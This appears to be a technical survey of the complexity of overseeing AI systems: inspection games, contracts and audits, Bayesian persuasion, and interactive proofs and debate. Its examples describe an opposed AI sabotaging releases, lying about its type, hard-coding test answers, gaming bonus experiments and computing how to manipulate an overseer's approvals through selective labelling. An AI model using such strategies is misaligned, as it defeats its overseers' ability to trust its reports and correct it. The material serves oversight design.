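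OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, released in November 2026, slightly strengthens the positive result. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that earlier polynomial algorithms could need more arithmetic operations when the input numbers had more digits. The new algorithm's operation count depends only on the number of variables and constraints. For the sequence form, the number of operations therefore depends on the size of the tree but not on whether the loss from a flaw is 9 or 9.000001. The algorithm doesn't make the tree smaller, and the problem was already in P.

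### What the guarantee requires

The manager needs to know every move the AI could make, even if she doesn't know which one it will choose. If the AI can also disable the review tool and the tree omits that move, the figure of 3.6 is not valid.

She also has to keep her random choice secret until the AI has committed to its own choice. An organization may prefer a fixed rule. Li and colleagues note that deterministic policies are easier to interpret and verify, which matters in regulated or safety-critical systems. In the inspection game, the best fixed rule is to review Monday's release every time, which raises the worst-case loss from 3.6 to 6.

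A fixed rule can also be harder to find. Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen's *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance* shows how to compute the best deterministic policy in time linear in the size of the game tree when there are no chance events. With chance events, the problem is NP-complete, even though both players have perfect recall. Li and colleagues prove this using the subset-sum problem, which involves choosing numbers from a list that add up to a target.

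Suppose the list is 3, 5, 8 and the target is 7. Chance picks a number from the list, and the overseer sees it and decides whether to include it. The opponent sees neither the number nor her decision, and chooses between two ways of scoring her. If the numbers her rule includes total s, her expected payoff is s under one scoring and 14 − s under the other, so she can guarantee 7 only if s is exactly 7. No selection has that total, and the best fixed rule guarantees only 6, for example by including just the 8. Randomizing lets her avoid the hard problem of finding numbers that add up exactly to the target. If she includes the 8 with probability 7/8 and never includes the others, the average total is 7, and so is her guarantee.

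The opponent in this proof has only two possible plans, so finding the overseer's best fixed rule remains NP-hard even if she narrows the AI's plan down to two candidates. If she knows the plan exactly, she can find her best response in linear time. If she can randomize, the problem is tractable even with a list of candidate plans, because each plan adds one linear constraint to the program.

If the AI opposes the manager, she gains by hiding her preferences, θ, whereas in an assistance game she does best to reveal them. Suppose a missed flaw causes a loss of 9 in Monday's release and 6 in Tuesday's, or the reverse, with equal probability, and only the manager knows which. She reviews the release that matters more to her. The AI has to guess where to put the flaw, and either choice causes an average loss of 3. If it knew her preferences, her average loss would be 3.6. However, the AI could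 learn them over many weeks by watching which releases she reviews.

### What caution costs when the AI is cooperative

Suppose the AI is loyal, but one of the releases contains an accidental flaw. The AI knows which one and tells the manager. If she trusts it, she reviews that release and loses nothing. Under the maximin policy she ignores the message and loses 3.6 on average, wherever the flaw is. She has to ignore it because, if she trusted such messages, an opposed AI would put the flaw in Monday's release and direct her to Tuesday's, and she would lose 9.

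If q is the probability that the AI is opposed, the overseer loses 9q on average by trusting it. Trust is therefore better than the maximin policy when q is below 0.4. The theorem that lets her do without the AI's plan does not estimate q, and a low estimate may be wrong for the AIs that are best at appearing loyal.

Caution can also lead her to do without the AI altogether. If the two releases together would save the shop 3, and she must accept both or neither, a maximin manager refuses them because 3 − 3.6 is negative. If the AI is loyal and makes no mistakes, she loses the full 3 by refusing. Most AIs would have goals that partly overlap hers. For such cases, Li and colleagues point to Stackelberg strategies, in which she commits to a policy and the AI responds in its own interest. Payments and commitments can then change how much the AI would gain from sabotage.

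### Reviewers who cannot confer

Suppose the manager is responsible for Monday's release and a colleague for Tuesday's, and they can't confer. They share one test machine for both days, and if both start a review, neither can finish. The manager starts a review with probability a, and the colleague with probability b. The chance of a completed review is a(1 − b) for Monday's release and b(1 − a) for Tuesday's. Their best choice is a = √7 − 2, or about 0.65, and b = 1 − a, which gives a worst-case loss of about 5.25, compared with 3.6 for a single reviewer.

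Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe how a team like this can be treated as one player with imperfect recall, who forgets what she did earlier. The sequence form no longer works because the colleague must use the same b whether or not the manager has started a review, so the products of probabilities stay in the problem. Koller and Megiddo proved that deciding whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard, and that her best policy may require irrational probabilities, as it does here.

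This game has no equilibrium. The reviewers can hold the loss to 3.6 or less against any fixed plan of the AI, and the AI can cause a loss of at least 5.25 against any fixed probabilities a and b. The loss at an equilibrium would have to satisfy both bounds, which is impossible. Tewolde and colleagues give a similar example in which a forgetful footballer takes a penalty. They prove that deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium is harder than NP under standard conjectures, even if a very small error is allowed.

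The reviewers could solve their problem by agreeing in advance on a secret list of random digits. If the week's digit is from 0 to 5, the manager reviews, and otherwise the colleague does. This brings the loss back down to 3.6 without any communication during the week. In general, though, finding the best way to use such a list is still NP-hard.

Li and colleagues collect the results for randomized policies in games written out as trees. The table classifies the complexity of deciding whether the overseers can guarantee a given reward, with a small error allowed in the harder cases.

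| | One AI with perfect recall | Several AIs that cannot confer |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer with perfect recall | P | coNP-complete |
| Several overseers who cannot confer | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete, or Δ₂ᴾ-complete if each team shares random digits |

A problem is in coNP if its "no" answers are quick to check. Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with calls to an NP solver. Σ₂ᴾ is like NP, except that the algorithm checking a "yes" answer may also call an NP solver.

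The right-hand column also covers an AI that an overseer has made forgetful, such as Tewolde and colleagues' example of an AI that is tested in simulation and then deployed without any memory of how it behaved in the test. The exact benefit to the overseer is hard to compute, but she can safely ignore it by assuming that the separate AIs share everything they know. This reduces her problem to the easy case, and her guarantee holds whether or not the AIs actually share information. She can't make the same assumption about her own reviewers, because a plan that relies on their sharing information fails if they don't.

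### Games too large to write out

These running times depend on the size of the game tree, which grows exponentially with the number of steps. Linear programming therefore takes exponential time for a zero-sum game described by its states and rules, if its horizon is shorter than the number of states. This is still better than the shared-reward case, because a Dec-POMDP with the same limit on its horizon is NEXP-complete.

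Requiring a deterministic policy removes this advantage. Li and colleagues studied games with short rules and a limited number of moves. Finding the best deterministic policy is PSPACE-complete if both sides see everything. It is NEXP-complete if some information is hidden and chance plays a part, but each side has perfect recall. If the opponents are a team whose members can't confer, the problem is complete for NEXP^NP, which is NEXP with an NP solver available.

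If only the AI's plan is hidden, the problem is much easier. In a stochastic game with perfect information, the two sides take turns, both see the state, and chance may affect what follows. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists quasi-polynomial algorithms for these games among OpenAI's October 2026 results. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that a polynomial-time algorithm followed in November. The overseer can therefore find the best result she can guarantee in time polynomial in the number of states, as in an MDP, even though she doesn't know the AI's policy and the game has no time limit.

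One-sided partially observable stochastic games lie between these cases. The AI sees the state and everything the manager sees and does, while she sees only her own observations. Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček showed in 2017 how to approximate the value of such games when later rewards are discounted. For each of her policies, let α(s) be the expected reward it guarantees from state s, whatever the AI does. If her initial belief gives probability b(s) to each state, the policy guarantees at least

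Σ b(s) α(s).

Each of the overseer's policies therefore has a value that is linear in her belief, and the value of the game at any belief is the highest of these values. An algorithm can bound the game's value from below by adding policies and from above by solving easier versions of the game, continuing until the two bounds are close. This method handles both the AI's private knowledge and its private plan, but it isn't guaranteed to run in polynomial time. Any POMDP is a one-sided game in which the AI has only one action, so the short-horizon problem is PSPACE-hard.

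### Ordered and unordered knowledge in long games

Suppose now that the overseers want to be certain of success in a game with no chance events and no limit on the number of moves. Reif and Peterson (1981), in *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information*, express the computation time in terms of S, the memory needed to store one position of the game. If the overseers see everything the AI sees, deciding whether they can force a win takes time exponential in S. For a single overseer who sees less than the AI, Reif showed in 1979 that it takes double-exponential time. What the AI can't see doesn't affect these times, because a policy that is certain to win must also beat an AI that happens to guess everything correctly.

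The extra exponential comes from tracking what the overseer doesn't know. A payment system with ten on-off settings has 1,024 states. If the manager sees only three of the settings, her knowledge is the set of states that fit what she has seen so far. The 1,024 states can form 2¹⁰²⁴ − 1 nonempty sets, a number with 309 digits. Treating each set as a position turns the game into a vastly larger one with perfect information.

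With a team of overseers, the same construction works if they can be ordered so that each sees everything the next one sees. The planner first replaces the positions with sets that represent the knowledge of the best-informed overseer who sees less than the AI. For the next overseer it forms sets of these sets, and so on down the chain. *Decision algorithms for multiplayer noncooperative games of incomplete information* (Peterson, Reif and Azhar, 2002) confirms that each further level of differing information adds an exponential to the computation required, and that this growth occurs in some games.

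| What the overseers see | Time to decide whether they can force a win |
|---|---|
| Everything the AI sees | Exponential in S |
| One overseer sees less than the AI | Double exponential |
| k ordered levels, all seeing less than the AI | k + 1 repeated exponentials |
| Two overseers, each seeing something the other cannot | Undecidable in general |

Two overseers with unordered information make the problem undecidable, even if the positions need only a fixed amount of memory. In a typical proof, the opponent privately tells each overseer when to recite the next stage of a program's run. Their answers must match if both are at the same stage, and if one is a stage ahead, its answer must follow from the other's by the program's rules. Neither overseer knows which stage the other has reached, so the only safe policy is to recite the true run. Whether they can win then depends on whether the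 program ever stops. Reif and Peterson state that every unordered pattern of viewing rights allows some undecidable game.

In 1990 Pnueli and Rosner proved a closely related result about automatically designing distributed systems whose components must meet a specification whatever their environment does. If two components receive separate inputs from the environment and can't communicate, no algorithm can always decide whether a suitable design exists. An algorithm does exist for components arranged in a pipeline, but its running time can grow by repeated exponentials. In 2005 Finkbeiner and Schewe proved that the problem is undecidable if and only if the system has an information fork, meaning that two components can each receive information from the environment that stays hidden from the other.

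A shop creates such a fork if one reviewer reads the AI's code, another reads customer complaints, and they can't confer. Copying every complaint to the code reviewer removes the fork, because that reviewer then sees everything the other sees. Giving each reviewer a few extra documents might not remove it, even though both would know more.

A deadline also makes the problem decidable, but the problem remains intractable when information is unordered. Peterson and colleagues state that any multiplayer game lasting at most T moves can be decided with memory of order T. This agrees with the PSPACE results for ordered information, but it conflicts with a theorem, which Li and colleagues credit to the same three researchers, that such games are NEXP-complete when information is unordered. Together, the two results would imply that PSPACE equals NEXP, which almost no complexity theorist believes.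 For two reviewers who can't confer, the safer reading is that a deadline turns an undecidable problem into one that provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

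## Mechanism design theorems: incentives for an AI with private information

Mechanism design studies how an overseer can set rules for an AI whose goals may only partly overlap with hers. The overseer, called the principal, commits to a rule that fixes what she will decide, pay or disclose in each case. The AI, called the agent, knows the rule and does whatever best serves its own goals. The principal looks for the rule that leaves her best off, given how the AI will respond.

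Economists sort these problems by what the agent hides. A hidden type is the AI's preferences, such as how much it wants computing time. A hidden signal is knowledge about the world that the overseer lacks, such as how often the bank confirms charges late. A hidden action is conduct the overseer can't see, such as whether the AI ran the slow tests, and in the broadest case it is the AI's whole plan. In an assistance game the human has the private preferences, but here the AI has them, and an AI with its own goals may gain by misreporting them.

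### Asking an AI what it wants

Suppose a spare server can run one job overnight. The AI is equally likely to be type A or type B, and only the AI knows which. The three possible jobs have the following values.

| | Large experiment | Small experiment | Sales report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI of type A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AI of type B | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Manager | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The manager wants the highest total value. If she knew the type, she would choose the sales report for A and the large experiment for B, for an average of 6. But if she asks, A will claim to be B, because the large experiment is worth 1 to it and the sales report is worth nothing. The best fixed rule that keeps A honest gives it the small experiment, which lowers the average to 5. If she instead picks the small experiment or the sales report with equal probability when A says it is A, the average rises to 5.5. A still has no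 reason to lie, because its expected value is 1 either way.

These numbers come from *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002), which introduced automated mechanism design, the use of an algorithm to find the best rule for one particular situation. The revelation principle lets the algorithm ignore rules under which the AI would lie. For any such rule, the manager could add software that takes a truthful report and submits the profitable lie on the AI's behalf. The result would be the same, and the AI would have no reason to deceive the software.

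Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best deterministic rule without payments is NP-complete, even with only two parties. Their main proof starts from the problem of finding a large set of points in a network with no links between them. Each point becomes a type, and the rule can treat each type generously or not. If it treats two linked types generously, one of them gains by posing as the other. The best rule under which no type gains by lying therefore identifies the largest unlinked set. Conitzer (2026) adds in *Open problem*, a note written in 2015, that the problem is NP-hard even if only one party reports a type.

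With lotteries, the problem becomes a linear program. Let p(o | θ) be the probability of outcome o after a report of θ (here the AI's type), and u(θ, o) the value of o to that type. Honesty requires

Σ p(o | θ) u(θ, o) ≥ Σ p(o | θ′) u(θ, o)

for every true type θ and false report θ′, where the sums run over outcomes. Both sides are linear in the unknown probabilities. A deterministic rule must also make every probability 0 or 1, and that extra condition is what makes the search hard. As with the best fixed review rule against an opposed AI, randomizing removes the need to find a combination that fits exactly.

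The program has an entry for each combination of reports, so its size is polynomial only when the number of AIs is fixed. If each AI has ten types, two AIs can send 100 combinations of reports and ten AIs can send ten billion.

Payments can make even deterministic rules easy to compute. Suppose the AI must pay, in some currency it values, for any loss its report causes the manager. Type B would pay 4 for the server and still gain 4, while type A would rather leave the server to her, so the average total reaches 6. This is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. Conitzer points out that it solves the problem in polynomial time if payments may leave a surplus and do not count as a loss. He leaves open whether finding the best deterministic rule is still tractable when all payments must cancel out.

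### Paying for conduct nobody sees

Now suppose the AI can test a change carefully, at a cost of 1 to itself, or carelessly, at no cost. The change succeeds with probability 0.9 after careful work and 0.5 after careless work. The manager sees only whether it succeeds, so she offers a bonus b for success. The AI works carefully if

0.9b − 1 ≥ 0.5b,

so b must be at least 2.5. She pays 2.25 on average. If she could watch the AI work, she could pay it just 1, so its hidden conduct costs her 1.25.

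This extra cost can lead her to accept careless work. If a success is worth v to her, offering the bonus is worthwhile only when 0.9(v − 2.5) is at least 0.5v, which means v is at least 5.625. Careful work is worth its actual cost whenever v exceeds 2.5. If v is between 2.5 and 5.625, she rationally offers no bonus and gets careless work.

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, describe the general method. Let action i cost the AI cᵢ and lead to outcome j with probability qᵢⱼ, and let tⱼ ≥ 0 be the payment for outcome j. The cheapest contract that induces action i minimizes Σ qᵢⱼtⱼ subject to

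Σ qᵢⱼtⱼ − cᵢ ≥ Σ qₖⱼtⱼ − cₖ for every other action k.

For each action, the manager solves a linear program to find the lowest payment, then subtracts that payment from the action's expected benefit to her. She picks the action with the largest difference. This takes time polynomial in the number of listed actions and outcomes.

Hermalin and Katz proved in 1991 that payments can induce an action unless some mixture of other actions produces the same distribution of outcomes with less effort from the agent. If hard-coding the expected answers passes the manager's tests as often as a real repair does, and is easier for the AI, no bonus for passing will induce the repair. The manager needs another outcome, such as the result of a hidden test, whose probability differs between hard-coding and repair.

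The best contract also depends on the exact probabilities. If careless work succeeds with probability 0.6 rather than 0.5, a bonus of 2.5 gives the AI an expected 1.5 for careless work and 1.25 for careful work after subtracting its cost, so the manager ends up paying for careless work. To get careful work, she needs a bonus of at least 3.33. If careless work succeeded with probability 0.8, she would need a bonus of at least 10.

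A linear contract, which gives the agent a fixed share of the principal's reward, is less sensitive to such errors. In 2015 Carroll proved that linear contracts give the principal the best worst-case guarantee when she knows only some of the agent's possible actions, a reasonable assumption for an AI that may find methods she has not thought of. But linear contracts can earn her less. In an example with three actions, Dütting and colleagues show that she earns 3 from the best linear contract and 3.5 from the best contract of any kind. With n actions, the best contract can earn her nearly n times as much as the best linear one.

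She can also learn a good linear contract much faster than a good general one. Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023 that the average loss per round from not knowing the best linear contract can fall as fast as S^(−1/3) over S rounds, up to logarithmic factors. For general contracts with m possible outcomes, the corresponding loss cannot always fall faster than S^(−1/(m+2)). With ten outcomes, cutting the loss tenfold takes about a thousand times as many rounds for linear contracts, and at least a trillion times as many for general ones in the worst case.

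### Where contracts become hard

If the hidden action is a whole plan, the method needs one program for each possible plan. The AI that received one of two signals for five steps already had 2³¹ plans, and each program would compare its plan with all the others. A plan made of separate tasks can be described briefly, but choosing the best one can be hard even for the AI. *When Contracts Get Complex* (2024) studies an agent who can choose any combination of actions, with diminishing returns from each extra action. Earlier hardness results for this model relied on the difficulty of the agent's choice, and the paper investigates whether the principal's problem is hard in its own right. Either source of hardness is a problem for an overseer, because she cannot predict a response that neither she nor the AI can compute.

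The number of possible outcomes can also be very large. A release with forty pass-or-fail checks has 2⁴⁰ of them, and a contract could set a different payment for each. *The Complexity of Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2020) studies outcomes of this kind, where each item succeeds independently with a probability that depends on the agent's action. If the agent has only a few actions and will accept one slightly worse for it than its best, an efficient algorithm finds a contract at least as good for the principal as the best contract for an agent that always takes its best action. With many actions, even getting within a constant factor of the best contract is NP-hard.

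Hiring several AIs can leave the manager with less than hiring none. Suppose a release succeeds with probability 0.5 if nobody tests it, 0.8 if one AI does and 0.9 if two do. A success is worth 1 to the manager, and testing costs each AI 0.04. One AI alone raises the probability by 0.3, so it needs a share of 0.04/0.3, or about 0.13, of each success to be willing to test. The manager keeps 0.69 on average. If she hires two, each adds only 0.1 to the probability the other achieves alone, so each needs a share of 0.04/0.1, or 0.4. She then keeps 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 on average, compared with 0.5 if she hires nobody.

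With many AIs, the overseer must choose among all possible teams. Finding the best team is NP-hard even if the AIs' contributions to the probability of success add up, although good approximations exist in that case and when contributions diminish as the team grows. If each AI also chooses among combinations of actions, *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2026) shows that the problem is hard to solve, and even to approximate, with only two AIs.

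### Unknown preferences and unseen conduct together

Suppose careful work lowers the payoff of some AIs by 1 and of others by 2, and the manager can't tell them apart. A bonus of 2.5 motivates only the first type. A bonus of 5 motivates both but gives the first type more than it needs. Letting each AI choose from a menu of contracts wouldn't help here, because both types would choose the bonus of 5. A menu becomes useful when there are more outcomes, because its contracts can reward different results, and each type may then prefer the contract meant for it.

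Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022) proved in *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently* that the best menu of ordinary contracts is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor, even with four outcomes and a fixed number of actions. The problem is solvable in polynomial time with two outcomes or a fixed number of types.

The problem becomes tractable again if each menu item can be a lottery over contracts. The AI picks an item, the manager draws a contract from it and announces the result, and the AI then decides how to work. A polynomial-time algorithm finds a menu of this kind that comes as close as desired to the best possible payoff.

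*Generalized Principal-Agency* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler algorithm that also shows why lotteries help. For each type and action, the manager chooses a probability π and a list of payments x. The expected payments contain the products πx, which would make the problem nonconvex. Replacing each product with one unknown, z = πx, removes the nonconvexity, as the sequence form did for games against an opposed AI. However, z can stay positive while π shrinks towards zero, which corresponds to an enormous payment with a tiny probability. Some problems therefore have menus that come arbitrarily close to the best payoff but none that reaches it.

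The same algorithm applies if the manager commits to an audit strategy instead of payments. An AI of unknown type reports its preferences, and she then randomly draws both an audit strategy and a recommended action for it. Without this extra randomization, even finding an approximately optimal strategy is NP-hard, whether she uses one strategy for all types or a separate one for each.

### Choosing what to inspect

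An overseer can often inspect some of the AI's work more closely. Suppose an inspection would reveal whether the AI tested a change carefully. The manager could inspect one change in a hundred at random and pay 100 if she finds careful work. The AI's expected payment for careful work is then 1, enough to cover its cost, and the manager's average payment falls from 2.25 to 1. Inspecting one change in ten thousand and paying 10,000 would give the AI the same incentive with fewer inspections.

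Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* that a best randomized contract often does not exist, because the manager can always improve by inspecting less often and promising a larger payment, until the promise exceeds any real budget. A best contract exists again if either the manager cannot commit to an inspection probability or an inspection can reduce a payment but never increase it.

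In their main model, a low-effort first check produces a signal, and a fixed policy determines which signals lead to a second check that takes more effort. Approximating the best policy within any constant factor is NP-hard. In the proof, each kind of misconduct leaves evidence in two places, and the first check points to a place at random. The overseer must be willing to inspect at least one of the two places for every kind of misconduct, and finding the smallest set of places that covers every kind is a standard hard problem. Allowing random inspection leaves the problem just as hard to approximate if she cannot commit to inspection probabilities.

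The problem is tractable if the AI has only a few possible actions. It is also tractable if the two checks are statistically independent given the action and better work makes high scores more likely on both. A second random sample of tests would fit this condition. Under this second condition, the overseer can induce the action that takes the most effort by rewarding only one combination of results.

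The agent in this paper is a company that sells access to AI models and could secretly substitute a cheaper one. Using data on three OpenAI models answering questions, Saig and colleagues found that the best contract called for inspecting only short answers. It paid $0.47 if a short answer beat a reference answer and $0.03 for a long answer without inspection. The customer's expected gain was $1.00, 14 percent more than under the best contract without selective inspection. In a coding example with two initial tests and eight further ones, the best policy at low testing costs was to run the further tests only if both initial tests passed. At higher costs, it was to run them only if both failed, and at still higher costs, not to run them at all.

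### When the AI holds the facts

In Bayesian persuasion, an informed sender commits to a policy for revealing information, and a receiver who knows the policy decides what to do. Suppose a third of the AI's releases are safe. The AI knows which ones, and it wants as many approvals as possible. The manager approves a release only if it is more likely safe than not. If the AI labels every safe release and just under half of the unsafe ones "safe", a release with that label is slightly more likely safe than not. She therefore approves every release labeled safe, which is nearly two thirds of the total.

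The overseer makes the correct decision about two thirds of the time, the same rate she would get by ignoring the AI and refusing everything. The AI gets all the benefit of its knowledge, even though it doesn't hide its reporting policy from her. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, Dughmi and Xu (2015) describe Kamenica and Gentzkow's original version of this example, in which a prosecutor persuades a judge.

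The sender, who is the informed party, can find the best policy for what to reveal by solving a linear program with one variable for each pair of a state and a recommended action. The constraints ensure that the receiver does best by following each recommendation. When the AI is the sender, an efficient algorithm for this problem computes how to manipulate the overseer. The algorithm helps the overseer if she is the sender, for example if she knows the audit dates and must decide how much to tell the AI about them.

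Computational hardness gives the receiver little protection from a manipulative AI. If the payoffs of her options are independent but follow different distributions, computing the AI's best expected payoff is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. But Dughmi and Xu give a fast sampling method that comes close to that payoff, provided the receiver will follow advice that is very slightly worse for her. Limiting the AI to a few messages makes its problem NP-hard to approximate in general. However, in *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication*, Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020) found tractable cases when the options are symmetric or independent. The limit would also restrict a loyal AI, which may need those messages to report what it knows.

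If the manager commits in advance to how she will act on each report, the problem becomes automated mechanism design with the AI's signal in place of its type, and the linear program for lotteries applies again. In the release example, its best solution is to refuse everything. This AI always wants approval, so it would always send whichever report was most likely to get it. Reports can help the manager only if the AI's interests depend on the facts or if she can reward accuracy later.

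A scoring rule does the latter. The manager asks for the probability p that a release will fail, and afterwards pays

1 − (x − p)²,

where x is 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise. If the AI believes the true probability is q, it expects 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)², which is highest at p = q. She doesn't need to know what the AI has seen, and the payment takes one line of arithmetic. Choosing the most effective scoring rule is a harder problem, which Gan, Han and colleagues relate to contract design.

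The incentive to be honest is weak when the lie is small. With q = 0.2, an honest AI expects a payment of 0.84, and one that reports no risk expects 0.80. The AI will therefore report no risk if that wins an approval it values at more than 0.04. Larger payments help, but the overseer cannot score a forecast about a release she has blocked, because she never learns whether it would have failed.

### Rewards and reports over time

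An overseer who deals with the same AI repeatedly can reward honest reports now with more freedom later. *On the Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Papadimitriou, Pierrakos and colleagues, 2014) shows how much a seller can gain from such promises. The seller offers a buyer one item now and another later, and the buyer at first knows only the first item's value. In one family of examples with a parameter n, selling the items separately at fixed prices earns less than 4 in total, but the seller can earn n by charging the full value the buyer reports for the first item and giving away the second with a probability proportional to that value. The buyer gains nothing by understating the value, because the money saved equals the expected value lost through a smaller chance of getting the second item.

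Finding the best deterministic mechanism for these two sales is strongly NP-hard, meaning it stays hard even when all the numbers in the problem are small. The best randomized mechanism can be found in polynomial time for any fixed number of buyers and periods. Both results assume the seller can bind herself to her promise. If she cannot, the best randomized mechanism may require at least three rounds of messages in the first period alone.

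*Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) studies a principal who takes all the actions but relies on the agent to report the state, like a manager who decides on releases from an AI's weekly report. For a fixed number of weeks, a linear program finds the best randomized rule in polynomial time. For a long horizon, guaranteeing more than 7/8 of the best payoff is NP-hard. A good rule may depend on the whole history of states and actions. Rules that ignore the past can be arbitrarily worse, and the best of them is equally hard to approximate.

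The computation is much easier if the agent is myopic, meaning it cares only about the current step. The best rule then depends only on the time, the current and previous states, and the previous action, and the running time grows linearly with the horizon. A manager might get the same benefit by using a fresh copy of the AI each week, if the copies did not care about one another's rewards.

*Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies an informed principal who advises an agent at every step. The best advice for a myopic agent can be computed in polynomial time. For a far-sighted agent, the best advice is NP-hard to approximate closely if the advice depends only on the current state. In one example, the principal attracts the agent to a new place with a useful tip. A myopic agent then continues to the principal's goal, which gives the principal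 a payoff of 6. A far-sighted agent keeps returning for more tips, and the principal gets only 4/3.

The principal can avoid this by threatening to stop all advice if the agent ever disobeys, and this policy is easy to compute. *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (2023) takes a less severe approach, in which the principal promises the agent a specific future reward and keeps the promise. The agent needs to consider only the promised amount, so each step can be checked separately. An overseer who withholds information as punishment would also make the AI worse at its job, so promises may suit her better.

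### Would an AI respond to incentives?

These theorems assume that the AI knows its own preferences and reliably chooses the best response. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it, and proposes measuring how strongly behaviour responds. A language model with no use for money might ignore a bonus of 2.5. The manager would then waste an average of 2.25 if the model is careful anyway, or 1.25 if it is always careless. Rewards need not be monetary, and the same paper treats continued service, retained memory and reputation as parts of the contract with a long-lived AI.

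The evidence on language models is mixed. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Phelps and Ranson in which a model's earlier alignment training could override what its current user wanted. In other experiments, models preferred enforceable incentive contracts to arrangements based on trust, and more deliberation brought their behaviour closer to the theory. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) reports that a simulated principal and agent, both using simple learning algorithms, converged to contracts and responses close to those predicted. Because that agent chose which model to run and how much effort to buy, the result is good evidence about a company that sells AI services, since companies respond to money, but weaker evidence about the model itself.

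The manager could test her own AI by varying the bonus. If the model of careful and careless work is right, the AI should succeed half the time with a bonus of 2 and 90 percent of the time with a bonus of 3. But an AI that recognized the experiment could work carelessly at 3 in the hope of getting 4, so the test is most reliable for AIs that do not plan that far ahead.

An AI may also not know its own type. It may never have faced the choice the overseer asks about, or its reports about its goals may not match what drives its behaviour. The revelation principle doesn't help then, because the mechanism would apply the AI's strategy to a wrong report. Contracts that depend only on results don't need the AI to report its type. Carroll's guarantee for linear contracts also doesn't require a list of everything the AI could do, though it does require that the AI pursue its share of the reward.

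*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) shows that a principal who ignores differences between her model of the environment and the agent's may design a poor contract or have it rejected. It proposes that she list a finite number of models the agent might hold and update their probabilities as she watches it act. Small errors in the agent's choices also make computation harder. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) finds that simple recommendations are no longer the best signals if the receiver may take any nearly optimal action. The linear program must instead include sets of actions the receiver might take, and its size is polynomial if the number of states is fixed.

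## Proof-system theorems: checking the claims of a more capable AI

Contracts and scoring rules work only if the AI responds to rewards, but proof systems let a weak verifier test a powerful prover's claims, whatever the prover's goals. Here the verifier is the manager, and the prover is an AI that knows more than she does and has far more computing power. A protocol must be complete, meaning a prover with a true claim can convince her. It must also be sound, meaning no prover can convince her of a false claim except with small probability.

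When the AI reports that no combination of settings causes a double charge, it has no example to show the overseer, but she may still be able to check the claim by asking questions.

### Questioning a single AI

Suppose a double charge occurs only if the code retries automatically (x = 1) and ignores late confirmations (y = 1). The formula xy equals 1 for the bad combination and 0 for the other three, so its sum over all four is the number of bad combinations. The sum is 1, but the AI claims it is 0.

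The manager asks for the sum over y, written as a formula in x. The correct answer is x·0 + x·1 = x. The AI can't send this, because the formula's values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 1, and they must add up to the 0 it claimed. Suppose it sends the constant 0 instead. The manager picks a random number for x, say 7, and the AI must now defend the claim that 7y adds up to 0 over y = 0 and y = 1. If it again sends 0 as its formula, she picks y = 5, computes 7 × 5 = 35, and rejects the claim because the AI's formula gives 0.

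Two different formulas of low degree agree at only a few numbers, so a false formula almost never has the right value at a random number. After each lie, the AI therefore almost always has to lie again, until it lies about something the manager can calculate. With forty settings, she asks forty questions instead of trying a trillion combinations. If the formula has degree at most 3 in each setting and she calculates modulo a prime near 10¹⁸, the probability that she accepts a false claim is at most about 10⁻¹⁶.

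Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan developed this technique, and Shamir used it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a polynomial-time verifier can check by questioning one prover. The result holds even if the verifier's questions consist only of coin tosses, as Feigenbaum (1998) explains in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*.

The manager had to replace an on-off setting with the number 7. She can do that in a formula, but a person can't judge a retry rule that is switched to 7. In complexity theory, human judgement would be treated as an oracle, a source of answers whose workings are hidden. Chang and colleagues proved in 1994 that IP = PSPACE fails for some oracles, so the theorem does not cover computations that rely on human judgement.

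### Two AIs that argue

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AIs argue opposite sides and a human picks the winner. Suppose a log holds 1,024 refunds that add up to $51,190. One AI, the proposer, says they add up to $51,200, and the other, the critic, disagrees.

The proposer must state a total for each half of the log, and the manager checks that the two totals add up to $51,200. At least one of them is false, and the critic picks a false one. The proposer then divides that half in two and states a total for each part, and they repeat this until, after ten rounds, only one refund is in dispute. The proposer says it was $60, and the manager looks it up and finds $50. She has done ten additions and one lookup instead of 1,024 lookups. If the proposer had told the truth throughout, the final lookup would have confirmed its claim whatever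 the critic picked.

The same method can settle how many of the trillion combinations of forty settings cause a double charge, using forty rounds and one test run. Irving and colleagues give a similar example about counting prime numbers, and show that a debate with polynomially many messages can decide any problem in PSPACE if both AIs play optimally. This result still holds when human judgement is used as an oracle, because the judge only has to rule on a real case at the end.

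The judge can also ignore most of the debate. If the proposer writes down the value of every gate in a logic circuit, the critic can name one gate whose value is wrong. For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates, about a million, the judge reads the gate's 20-bit name and the claimed values of the gate and its two inputs, 23 bits in total. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Debate is efficient with your time* to prove that, for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits logarithmic in the length of the question.

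### What the debaters see and remember

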